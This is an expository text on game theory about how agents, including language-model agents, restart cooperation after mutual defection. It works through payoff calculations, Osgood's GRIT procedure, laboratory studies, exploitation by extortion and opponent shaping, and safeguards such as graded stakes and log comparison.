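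To test whether its partner plays tit-for-tat, an agent can cooperate once, defect in the next round, and cooperate twice more only if the partner cooperated in that round. Over 20 rounds, this earns 1 point less than two offers in a row if the partner plays tit-for-tat, and 1 point more if the partner never responds to cooperation. It is therefore the better choice whenever the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is below one half.

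The agent defects in the same round in which the partner responds, and a partner with a longer memory may not tolerate that. For example, CAPRI, Murase and Baek's favorite among the strategies they found, looks at the last three rounds. It answers a cooperative move made during mutual defection, but it defects whenever play departs from a short list of sequences. The figures below show how much more or less the agent earns over 20 error-free rounds than it would by defecting throughout.

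| Opening | Tit-for-tat partner | CAPRI partner | Permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer, then copying | +30 | +2 | −1 |
| One offer, one defection, then two more offers if the partner answered | +36 | +1 | −1 |
| Two offers in a row, then copying | +37 | +37 | −2 |

With CAPRI, both of the openings that lose fewer points end in mutual defection again. An agent that doesn't know which reciprocal rule its partner follows should therefore make two offers in a row, even though this loses 1 more point if the partner doesn't reciprocate.

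The second offer also shows that the first was deliberate, since a steady defector rarely cooperates by accident twice in a row.

### Working out whether an offer pays

With 20 rounds left, an agent that keeps defecting earns 20 points. If it makes two offers to a tit-for-tat partner, it gets nothing in the first round and 3 points in each of the other 19, for a total of 57 and a gain of 37. Against a permanent defector it gets nothing for two rounds and 1 point in each of the other 18, so it loses 2 points. If p is the chance that the partner reciprocates, the opening pays when

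37p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/39, or about 5%

With n rounds left, the gain is 2n − 3, and the opening raises the expected score if p exceeds 2/(2n − 1). Not knowing when the game will end makes little difference. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.95, which also gives 20 rounds on average, the expected gain is again 37 and the break-even value of p is 5%.

| Situation | Gain with tit-for-tat | Loss with a permanent defector | Break-even chance |
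|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds left | 37 | 2 | 5% |
| 10 rounds left | 17 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 rounds left | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 rounds left | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 20 rounds left, S = −10 | 27 | 22 | 45% |
| 20 rounds left, partner misreads each offer with probability 5% | 35.9 | 2 | 5.3% |

The figures for short games are too favorable if the partner can think ahead, because such a partner may stop cooperating before the end.

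A very bad payoff for cooperating alone changes the decision far more than a short horizon does. With S = −10, the agent loses 11 points on each unanswered offer and needs an almost even chance that its partner is a reciprocator. If only 10 rounds are left, it needs a 76% chance. At this payoff, making a single offer and then copying the partner's moves is worse than making no offer. Even with a partner willing to cooperate, the two agents end up alternating between cooperation and defection. The agent then averages −2.5 points per round, which over 20 rounds leaves it 70 points worse off than if it had made no offer.

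In the last row of the table, perception errors affect only the two offers. If the partner misreads one offer, the two agents take turns defecting, and the gain drops from 37 to 25 or 28, depending on which one the partner misread. This hardly matters with the standard payoffs, because alternation still yields more than mutual defection. But with S = −10, the same misreading rate raises the break-even chance from 45% to 57% if the agent keeps copying after the alternation starts.

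Implementation errors do less harm because an agent that sees its own offer fail can repeat it. With a tit-for-tat partner, the agent loses only 1 or 2 points by repeating the offer.

Estimating p is hard, and general statistics about partners can mislead. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes language models as mostly using cooperative strategies such as unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat. But an unconditional cooperator would never have settled into mutual defection, so only the tit-for-tat share counts toward p. Some models also behave like grim trigger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a 2023 model, kept defecting after a single defection even if the other agent later cooperated. Waiting for a language model to cooperate first looks unpromising, since models in the benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) defected 80% to 100% of the time against co-players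 that had defected in the previous round.

Even so, 5% is a low threshold. With the standard payoffs and a reasonable number of rounds left, making the offer is sensible unless the agent has strong evidence that its partner won't return to cooperation.

### Planning the offer

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known full procedure for moving first to end mutual hostility in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) and meant it for the Cold War, in which he thought each side's threats were driving the other's. One side would announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out, invite the other to respond, and take bigger steps if it did. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules for this, which cover most of what an agent has to decide before it makes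 the first move, starting with how much to risk.

Osgood's first two rules require that no step weaken the initiator's ability to respond to an attack. Within that limit, the risk of each step should depend on how much the other side has reciprocated so far. If the other side hasn't reciprocated, the steps continue at about the same size. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn writes that Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince the other side that something had really changed.

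Starting small helps most when S is very low. Suppose S = −10, 20 rounds remain, and the agent can risk just a tenth of the task in each of the first two rounds. If both offers go unanswered, the agent loses 2.2 points instead of 22. If the partner answers and both cooperate fully from round 3, the agent gains 35.1 points. The chance of an answer needed to break even therefore falls from 45% to about 6%.

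This calculation assumes that a partner who returns a small favor will also return a large one. The arms-control researcher Sarah Bidgood cites Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures a partner will stay trustworthy when the stakes are higher, and that each round of concessions makes cheating more tempting. Raising the stake in several steps limits how much a partner can take at each step. An agent that goes straight from a tenth of the task to the full task risks losing 11 points in a single round.

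Two full-size offers are enough for tit-for-tat and CAPRI. Osgood recommended persisting much longer. His ninth rule is to continue for a considerable period even if the other side doesn't reciprocate at all, because each announced step adds to the pressure. That makes sense for a partner that is slow to respond. If a partner is certain to cooperate after five offers, an agent with 20 rounds left still gains 25 points by making them. But five offers to a permanent defector lose 5 points, so the chance that the partner will respond has to be 17% for the agent to break even, instead of 5%.

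Osgood recommended announcing each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and inviting the other side to reciprocate without saying exactly how. A precise demand would sound like a threat, and he believed that threats and conciliatory moves destroy each other's credibility. An announced step has to go ahead on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing in return. He also wanted steps that the other side can easily verify, since even a real concession can be misinterpreted. For software agents, this mostly means choosing an offer that leaves a record both can read, such as a delivery receipt, which makes perception errors less likely.

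If one agent makes the offer with 20 rounds left, it gets 57 points and its partner gets 62, so each would rather the other went first. But in every round they wait, each agent gets 2 points less than it would from mutual cooperation. An agent that waits w rounds for its partner's offer therefore gains 5 − 2w points compared with making the offer right away. Waiting is better only if the partner makes the offer within two rounds, and nothing in a run of mutual defection suggests that it will.

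With simultaneous moves, the partner's answer to the second offer arrives in round 3, so an agent should wait until then before giving up. If it sees defection in rounds 2 and 3, a tit-for-tat partner must have misread both offers, which happens once in 400 cases at a 5% misreading rate. Repeating the two offers is then worthwhile only if the agent was initially more than about 96% sure that its partner plays tit-for-tat. The agent can still forgive defections at random later, as generous tit-for-tat does, in case the partner changes. It should limit repeated offers more strictly if the partner takes advantage of them.

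Osgood's rules differ somewhat between versions. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six from the 1962 book, including one that the other side should be unable to predict where and when a step will come until it is announced. That rule is not among the ten. Bidgood notes that a ten-point list Osgood published in 1980 puts much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

### The exchange of 1963

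Osgood considered the second half of 1963 the one real-world test of his strategy. On June 10, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and resume only if another country tested there. Five days later, the Soviet leader Khrushchev welcomed the move and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. A direct communications link and a partial test ban followed. Osgood judged that each side had answered most of the other's steps with ones of similar importance.

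GRIT probably did not guide any of this. According to Bunn, Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers. But Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the June speech. The exchange also came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had already given both governments a strong reason to reduce tensions.

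The exchange had stalled by autumn, even though the Soviet Union was still responding. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account the magazine quotes, blamed high public expectations, objections from West Germany and other allies, and the approaching election year. The Soviet Union had also begun making its own offers, which the American government would have had to answer.

Horowitz, an early critic, argued in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the approach depends on the other side's willingness and ability to follow. He thought national interests and domestic politics might prevent it from following even if its leaders were reasonable. For an agent, willingness and ability are both part of p.

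### Laboratory tests of Osgood's procedure

Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested GRIT in a series of experiments where people played the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated partner. These studies had no flipped or misread moves, so they show how people respond to an offer they saw correctly.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each. The partner followed one of four programs:

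- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, an announcement of each choice, and some retaliation when the subject exploited it
- a competitive program that used its announcements to deceive
- tit-for-tat without messages
- cooperation in half of all rounds

Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with any of the other three programs. The difference disappeared toward the end of the last ten rounds, in which all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it. So steady cooperation eventually had the same effect without announcements, but it took longer.

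*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) later compared GRIT with tit-for-tat and with silent, unconditional cooperation. In the experiment, 87 people first played ten rounds against a partner that cooperated half the time. For the next ten rounds, the partner switched to one of the three strategies. Only GRIT made people more cooperative, and it worked on those classified as competitive as well as those classified as cooperative.

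That is a reason not to rely on the two-move calculation when the partner is a person. Tit-for-tat reciprocates any cooperative move it sees, but people seem to want to know what the move means. However, neither experiment separates the effect of the announcements from that of the retaliation. The GRIT partner made announcements and retaliated, the constant cooperator did neither, and the tit-for-tat partner retaliated silently. A silent partner that cooperated steadily and retaliated only sometimes might have done better than the constant cooperator or the tit-for-tat partner.

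Both of these experiments started from mixed play or from no history at all, which is easier to escape than settled mutual defection. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) came closer to that state in two studies with 200 people. In the first, the partner began by escalating the conflict, for example by never cooperating, or by using threats to get cooperation and then exploiting it. The partner then switched to carefully announced conciliation, and people cooperated significantly more after every kind of bad start. In the second study, the partner first used threats, insults or challenges, and conciliation worked after all three. When the partner then went back to competing without announcing it, people quickly became highly competitive again. Conciliation can therefore restore cooperation after a bad history, but that cooperation is fragile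 at first.

### Language-model agents that open by yielding

The same kind of opening has worked between language models, in games where players can cooperate to varying degrees. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used separate instances of Google's Gemini Pro that couldn't communicate or see each other's reasoning. In one game, the agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and paid what they bid. If both cut their bids by the same factor, each gets the same share for less money, so bidding low is the cooperative move.

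When neither agent can gain by changing its bid alone, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.50 per round. This corresponds to mutual defection. An agent that cuts its bid to 0.1 while the other stays at 0.5 earns only 0.23. If the other also bids 0.1, both earn 0.90.

In one run, the first agent lowered its bid to 0.1 and the second lowered its bid to 0.2. The first agent then got the smaller share, but it kept its bid at 0.1 instead of retaliating. It wrote that it did so because its profit had still gone up, to 0.566, and because the other agent hadn't yet seen the low bid when it chose its own. Over repeated runs of ten rounds each, the agents reached the bids that gave them the highest combined profit.

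The agents got this strategy from their prompt, which explained why lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested a very low bid as a signal of cooperative intent, and told them to match low bids and punish exploitation. It also suggested holding the signal for another round because the opponent would not have seen it yet, which is the same reason for making two offers instead of one. Agents whose prompt only asked them to maximize their total profit over all rounds changed their behavior very slowly. The experiment shows that a language model can make an opening offer when someone describes how, and that another model with similar instructions will reciprocate.

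The second game was a market in which two producers choose how much to sell, and higher total output lowers the price. Both started at 5.0 units, the selfish equilibrium, which earns each of them 25 points. The first agent cut its output to 4.0 in round 2 and lost 1 point because the other stayed at 5.0. It then cut to 3.75, the other agent cut to 4.0, and by round 5 both were at 3.75 and earning about 28 points each. This is close to the sequence Osgood described, in which one side makes a small concession, then a somewhat larger one, and the other side reciprocates before the total loss has grown much.

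The researchers then tested a breakdown in cooperation by overriding the second agent's output. In round 6 they raised it to 5.625, the most profitable way to exploit a partner producing 3.75, and the first agent retaliated by raising its own output to 5.0. In round 7 they cut the second agent's output to 2.5, well below its fair share, and the first agent immediately returned to 3.75.

The forced betrayal resembles an implementation error, since the first agent could see the output the other actually produced. But the researchers also forced the corrective move, so the test doesn't show whether a language model would make one after its own mistake. The correction also came after only one round of retaliation, when cooperation was probably much easier to restore than after a long conflict. It went beyond a return to the normal output of 3.75, so it isn't clear whether that return alone would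 have been enough. Yao and colleagues used mainly one model and show only a few runs.

Cooperation also faded near the end of the ten rounds. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round the agents played purely for their own profit. An agent that made an unconditional offer that late would have had little time to recover the profit it gave up.

With more than two agents, the result depended on what each could observe. When they could see each other's choices, the agents learned to cooperate much as two agents did. When they saw only the total, they acted erratically and never came close to the best joint outcome, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about fairness, which they can't judge from a total. A simpler obstacle to restarting cooperation is that if one of five agents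 cuts its bid, the other four see only a slightly lower total and can't tell who made the offer, or whether anyone did.

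## How unconditional offers are exploited and how to limit the loss

When an agent makes an offer to a partner that keeps defecting, the agent loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, which hardly matters over a long game. The loss becomes serious when the partner can get more offers, either by waiting or by returning under a new name.

### Defecting until the next offer

Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but makes two offers in a row after every k rounds of mutual defection. Without errors, a partner that always defects gets 5 points in two of every k + 2 rounds and 1 point in the rest.

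| Rounds of mutual defection before each pair of offers | Defector, points per round | Agent, points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 48 | 1.16 | 0.96 |

If the gap between offers is only one round, the partner earns more by defecting than the 3 points per round it would get from cooperating. If the gap is longer than two rounds, the partner does better by cooperating, but the offers still weaken its incentive to do so. With a gap of eight rounds, a defector that switches to cooperation gains 1.2 points per round, compared with 2 if the agent made no offers.

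A partner that learns from its payoffs may never learn that cooperation is better. In Q-learning, a standard method, the learner estimates what each move will earn, usually picks the move with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, points out that such a learner will eventually learn that defection earns more than cooperation against a partner that always cooperates. He also gives an example in which the learner fails to approach the best strategy against a randomized version of tit-for-tat, however much it explores.

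In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a learner can take from an agent that always tries to help it. Their game uses the standard payoffs except that T = 4. By the end of training, the helpful agent averaged 0.7 points, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. Its partner, which used PPO, a common learning algorithm, averaged 3.7.

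A partner can also use a fixed schedule to predict when it can defect safely. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but cooperates unconditionally in every third round. A partner that defects only in the round before each of these never faces retaliation and averages 3.67 points per round, while the agent averages 2. If the agent instead forgives each defection with probability 1/3, the same pattern of defections earns the partner an average of exactly 3, the same as always cooperating.

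### Returning under a new name

Tit-for-tat cooperates with every stranger. A partner that defects every round and changes its name after each one therefore gets 5 points every time, and the agent gets 0. Limiting how much the agent can lose to each partner doesn't help, because the limit resets with every new name.

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how free name changes affect a large community. Players meet in random pairs, and after each round a fraction α of them leave and are replaced by newcomers. Everyone can see the full record of every name. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Players sometimes make a move they did not intend.

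If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by following a rule of defecting only against those who broke the rule in the previous round. If names are free, a player can defect and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. With α = 0.1 and very few errors, established players must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time to remove the incentive to take a new name.

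The average payoff then falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with occasional errors, provided α is below 0.3. Honest newcomers bear this loss because nobody can tell them apart from cheats returning under new names. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* finds the same tradeoff in an evolutionary model. Tit-for-tat is not stable against players who change names unless new identities cost enough. Trusting strangers less keeps such players out but lowers everyone's welfare.

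An entry fee would replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poorer honest players. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose giving each person one pseudonym per community. An issuer checks the applicant's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other players can then rely on the pseudonym's record, and nobody can link the pseudonym to the person. For software agents, the issuer would have to limit pseudonyms per operator, because one operator can start any number of agents.

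### Extortion

A partner can also take advantage of an agent while cooperating much of the time. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one strategy can do this through extortion, by enforcing a zero-determinant relation that favors its user:

(extorter's payoff − P) = χ × (partner's payoff − P), with χ greater than 1

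With χ = 3, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is three times its partner's. One such strategy, with the standard payoffs, is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The final zero means that the extorter never cooperates after mutual defection, so its partner always has to cooperate first.

If the partner always cooperates and there are no errors, this extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points, and the partner averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. At χ = 10, the averages are 4.13 and 1.31. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that the partner still can't do better against a fixed extorter than by always cooperating. Any reply that lowers the extorter's payoff also lowers the partner's.

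The table shows what different replies earn against the χ = 3 strategy.

| Agent's strategy | Agent, points per round | Extorter, points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tit-for-tat ends in mutual defection against an extorter because it keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, and the payoff relation the extorter enforces allows equal payoffs only at P, the mutual-defection payoff. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defense against extortion when players move in sequence.

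*Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares this choice to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with less. If the agent refuses, it loses 0.91 points per round and the extorter loses 2.73. If the extorter gives in after 10 rounds and cooperates fully, the agent gains 1.09 points per round from then on and recovers its loss in 9 rounds. If the extorter is a fixed program, the agent never recovers the loss.

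Generous tit-for-tat is a useful compromise when the agent doesn't know which kind of extorter it faces. The agent keeps more than half of what it would gain by giving in. The extorter gets 2.62 points but could get 3 by cooperating, so an extorter that responds to its payoffs has a reason to start cooperating.

People often refuse extortion even when refusing lowers their own payoff. In a laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extorters as with generous strategies. Extorters still earned more than the people they played, but generous strategies earned more than extorters. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), which describes the experiment, disputes that generosity earns more in general and suggests that the participants may have had too little opportunity to learn.

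Extorters also do badly with each other, since two of them get stuck in mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin found that extorters succeed only in very small populations, and that generous strategies can replace them in larger ones. This is little help to an agent that must deal with one extorter for a long time.

### Agents trained to exploit learners

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues published LOLA, a method that also accounts for how the agent's moves will change what its partner learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat on their own, in a game where ordinary learners kept defecting. M-FOS, a 2022 method, shapes the partner's learning without an explicit model of the partner.

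The same ability can be used to exploit a partner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested a method called DUOS with the standard payoffs and no flipped or misread moves. The agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds each. After each match, a naive learner adjusted its strategy to do better against the one it had just faced. DUOS also adjusted its strategy, using an update rule trained to maximize its payoff over the whole series.

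At first, both players cooperated in about half of rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. The learner averaged 0.90 points over the series, so it would have done better by always defecting.

| Method | Its own points per round | Naive learner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| LOLA, with a model fitted to the partner's moves | 2.90 | 2.60 |

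DUOS gets these results by changing its strategy as the learner adapts, whereas a Press-Dyson extorter follows one fixed rule. When Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS fixed on its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

When DUOS played against a copy of itself, both copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, averaged only 1.42 and 1.35 points against each other. Lee and colleagues' training set-up may help explain the difference, since DUOS had practiced against copies of itself as well as against naive learners.

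An agent that keeps learning while it makes offers could end up in the naive learner's position, and its rising cooperation rate would look like a successful repair. Its payoff is a better warning sign. If the agent averages less than P over many rounds, it should stop making offers, because it could get at least P by defecting.

Lee and colleagues also trained their rule against opponents designed to exploit it. In matching pennies, a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, this cut the amount an exploiter could win from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it changed DUOS's average tournament score by only 0.02 points, within the margin of error.

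### Sustaining cooperation with a learning partner

After measuring how badly the purely helpful agent did, Morri and colleagues gave it a way to defend itself. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), uses only the agent's own rewards and works as follows:

1. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move it might make.
2. It estimates the partner's payoff by swapping the two players' roles in its own reward estimates. This requires both players to have the same moves and the same kind of game, although their exact payoffs can differ.
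3. It learns a cooperative policy, which adds the partner's estimated payoff to its own, and a punishing one, which subtracts it.
4. While cooperating, it keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's moves are for it than a cooperative partner's would be. The total can't fall below zero.
5. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for K rounds, resets the total and starts cooperating again without waiting for the partner.

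The last step is an unconditional offer made on a schedule, so its safety depends on how long the punishment lasts. If n defections trigger K rounds of punishment, a steady defector averages (5n + K)/(n + K) with the standard payoffs. This is more than the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation when K is less than n. The agent therefore has to punish for at least as many rounds as the defections it first tolerates.

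The switching agent got the PPO learner to cooperate. Two PPO learners playing each other had ended in mutual defection, with a combined 2 points per round, but a PPO learner paired with the switching agent reached a combined 5.99 of a possible 6. This worked whether the switching agent had learned its two policies beforehand or was still learning them during the game.

The results were weaker in a task where two agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, which earns no reward, and each agent can temporarily disable the other. The pair's total reward averaged 18 with the purely cooperative agent, 16 with the switching agent and 14 with two PPO learners. These averages varied by up to 5 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The switching agent tried to disable its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent. Morri and colleagues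 conclude that punishment helps less when the main problem is coordination.

The reported tests of this method include no flipped or misread moves. If the cooperative policy cooperates almost every time, a partner's cooperative move barely lowers the running total, so accidental defections would add up until the agent punished an honest partner. A partner using the same method might then punish the agent in return. The method has also been tried only with two players, against partners that were not trying to manipulate it.

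### How forgiveness lets defectors return

Exploitation can also arise in a population where every agent began with a safe rule. For example, agents that play generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1 and 5% implementation errors average 2.67 points with each other, because errors still start some retaliation. An agent that always tries to cooperate averages 2.82 with them, because it never retaliates.

If agents copy whichever strategy scores best, unconditional cooperation spreads until about two-thirds of the population uses it. But a steady defector gets 4.70 points against an unconditional cooperator, compared with 1.66 against a generous agent. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 40% of the population, defectors outscore both other types and begin to spread.

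With q = 1/3, generous agents and unconditional cooperators both score about 2.86 points, so unconditional cooperation can still spread by chance. Developers could also cause this shift by tuning agents only against cooperative partners, because that rewards agents for giving up retaliation.

Rules that exploit unconditional cooperators prevent this first step. Murase and Baek report that CAPRI, which met that requirement in their search, resists replacement at any population size and benefit-to-cost ratio. In the simulations in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), strategies evolved toward cooperation or defection depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and how much players remembered.

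### When outsiders pay for the cooperation

Restoring cooperation between two agents can harm other people. When the two producers in Yao and colleagues' market game each cut their output from 5 to 3.75 units, their profit per unit sold rose from 5 to 7.5. If the relation between price and demand is a straight line, buyers lost about 22 points, while the two producers together gained about 6.

Pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved that Q-learning programs can settle on almost any pair of payoffs that both players prefer to what they could secure on their own, including the payoffs from collusive prices. The programs have to start close enough to strategies that produce those payoffs, and this part of the proof assumes that each program can see the other's moves.

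Compte studied how Q-learners return to cooperation after a long breakdown. Mutual defection traps them because leaving it usually requires both to try cooperating at about the same time. Random shocks to payoffs make this harder, especially when each player has its own shocks, because a player then can't tell from its payoff what the other did, much as with a perception error.

Compte then gave the learners a built-in bias toward cooperation and let each player choose the bias size that earned it the most. In a prisoner's dilemma with noisy payoffs, the biased learners cooperated about as well as they did without noise. In a market with two sellers, they mostly charged more than the competitive price, with occasional periods of disorder. He warns that regulators may find such a bias hard to detect.

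If the agents are sellers, the forgiving bias harms buyers by restoring a cartel after a price war. Safeguards against exploitation can't prevent this, because neither seller is exploiting the other. Before giving an agent a recovery rule, a developer has to check whom the restored cooperation would harm.

### Choosing safeguards

The safeguards below limit different kinds of loss, so an agent will often need more than one.

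| Safeguard | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total loss | Repeated offers to a partner that never answers | The agent may give up on a partner that would respond later |
| Small, reversible stakes | The loss from one offer, which is 0.1 points if the agent risks a tenth of the task | Cooperation on a tenth of the task also brings only a tenth of the gain |
| Random timing | Defections timed to escape retaliation | The agent can't announce its offers in advance |
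| Persistent identities | Repeated first offers to the same partner under new names | Someone has to issue and check them, and users may lose privacy |
| Offers that grow only when answered | Large losses to a partner that has not yet cooperated | Full cooperation takes longer to reach |

A cap on offers works best if the allowance slowly refills. If the agent allows itself one more offer every 50 rounds, it loses at most 0.02 points per round to a steady defector, whose average score rises only to 1.08. A partner that was offline or under orders to defect still gets another chance. Where partners can easily take new names, the agent also needs a cap on its combined losses to all new partners.

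Making offers at random times doesn't reduce losses to an agent that always defects, because that agent exploits every offer whenever it comes. Random timing also conflicts with Osgood's advice to announce each conciliatory step, so it suits routine forgiveness better than a deliberate attempt to end a long conflict.

Growing offers protect against several kinds of exploitation. Suppose the agent risks 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the task in successive rounds and then the whole task, moving up only if its partner cooperated. Two honest agents that cooperate from the start each lose 5 points compared with full cooperation from the first round. If a partner cooperates three times and then defects at 0.8, the agent loses 0.8 points after gaining 1.4. With S = −10, it would lose 8.8 points, so the stakes should rise more slowly.

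This schedule also makes changing names unprofitable. A partner that cooperates until the first full-size offer, defects on it and returns under a new name averages 2.4 points per round, while one that stays and cooperates averages 3. Friedman and Resnick note that slow-start schemes are less efficient than dues, because some of what a newcomer loses through dues goes to established players, while small stakes waste part of the possible gain. But dues require a shared record and a rule that the whole community follows, whereas a single agent can start small on its own.

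Because moves can be misread, the agent should lower the stake by only one step after an observed defection. If it returned to the smallest stake every time, two honest agents would each lose another 5 points after a single misread move. If it drops one step, from the whole task to 0.8 of it, each loses 0.4 points, provided both cooperate in the next round.

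## Repairing cooperation with messages, apologies and compensation

A tit-for-tat agent responds to every defection in the same way, whether it was an accident, a punishment or an attempt at exploitation. The other agent can send a message explaining which it was. Two agents can also use messages to find out that they remember a round differently, or to agree on a round in which to resume cooperating.

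Agreeing on a round in which both agents will cooperate again saves points even when neither doubts the other, because neither has to take the loss of cooperating first. One round of mutual cooperation is enough to restart cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. However, a partner that plans to keep defecting can send the same messages as an honest one.

### Comparing two records of the same rounds

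Suppose X and Y play tit-for-tat and both cooperate in round 2, but X misreads Y's move as a defection. X therefore retaliates in round 3, and Y retaliates in round 4. Before round 5, they exchange logs.

| Round | X's move, in both logs | Y's move, in X's log | Y's move, in Y's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | D | C |
| 3 | D | C | C |
| 4 | C | D | D |

The logs differ in one entry, Y's move in round 2. Y can now see why X defected in round 3, and X can see that Y has no record of defecting first, so they can agree to cooperate in round 5. Each has lost 1 point over the two rounds of retaliation. If they had not exchanged logs, the alternating retaliation would last about 10 rounds at 5% noise, and each would lose about 5 points. When agents play contrite tit-for-tat, comparing logs can restore their shared record of who is in good standing after a misreading destroys it.

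Both agents now know that their records differ, but not whose is right. If Y had defected in round 2 and then written C in its log, the table would look the same. X could also lie by claiming to have read a defection when it had read cooperation. Whether either lie benefits the agent telling it depends on what the agents do after a disputed round. The next table assumes that they compare logs immediately, and shows what each lie gains over two rounds of honest cooperation.

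| Response to a disputed round | Y defects and denies it | X invents a defection by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Y gains 2 | X gains nothing |
| X defects once and Y accepts it | Y loses 1 | X gains 2 |
| Both defect once | Y gains nothing | X loses 2 |

If both agents defect after a dispute, neither lie benefits the agent that tells it. But X then has no reason to report a real defection, because it gets 2 more points in the next round by staying silent. A partner that knows this can defect freely.

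A delivery receipt from a service that neither agent controls would settle the dispute. Without one, X can accept a limited number of denials. Hutter's limit at 5% noise is 9 unprovoked defections per 100 cooperative moves. Noise would cause about 5 of these, so about 4 could be deliberate. A liar would gain a total of 8 points from those 4, and X would lose 12.

The agents should also exchange their logs at the same time. If Y sees X's log first, Y learns whether X noticed the defection and has to lie only if X noticed it. To prevent this, each agent can first send a cryptographic hash of its log, which commits the agent to the contents without revealing them.

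### Communication under private monitoring

In games with private monitoring, each player gets its own imperfect signal of what the others did. A standard example is a cartel whose members can secretly undercut the agreed price. Each firm sees only its own sales, which also fall by chance, so a firm with low sales may suspect cheating while the others see nothing wrong. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) addressed this problem by constructing equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they observed. They proved folk theorems, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation.

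Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studied the same kind of game and stressed that honest reports are hard to get, because a player who has seen a defection won't report it if the resulting punishment also hurts them. In a group of three or more, the others may be able to detect the defection without that player's report, and Compte proved a folk theorem for such groups. His result for two players was less general, but he showed that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. An independent logging service might give two software agents some of the benefit of a third player.

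Compte also found that players lose less when deterring defection if they delay their reports. One reason is that honest players are punished less often. If two honest agents each misread 5% of moves and punish every disputed round, they will punish each other in almost one round out of ten. If they instead compare logs every 100 rounds and punish a player only for more than 9 disputed moves, an honest player has about a 3% chance of punishment at each comparison. But the agents have to keep cooperating until they compare logs, and two tit-for-tat agents would spend much of that time retaliating.

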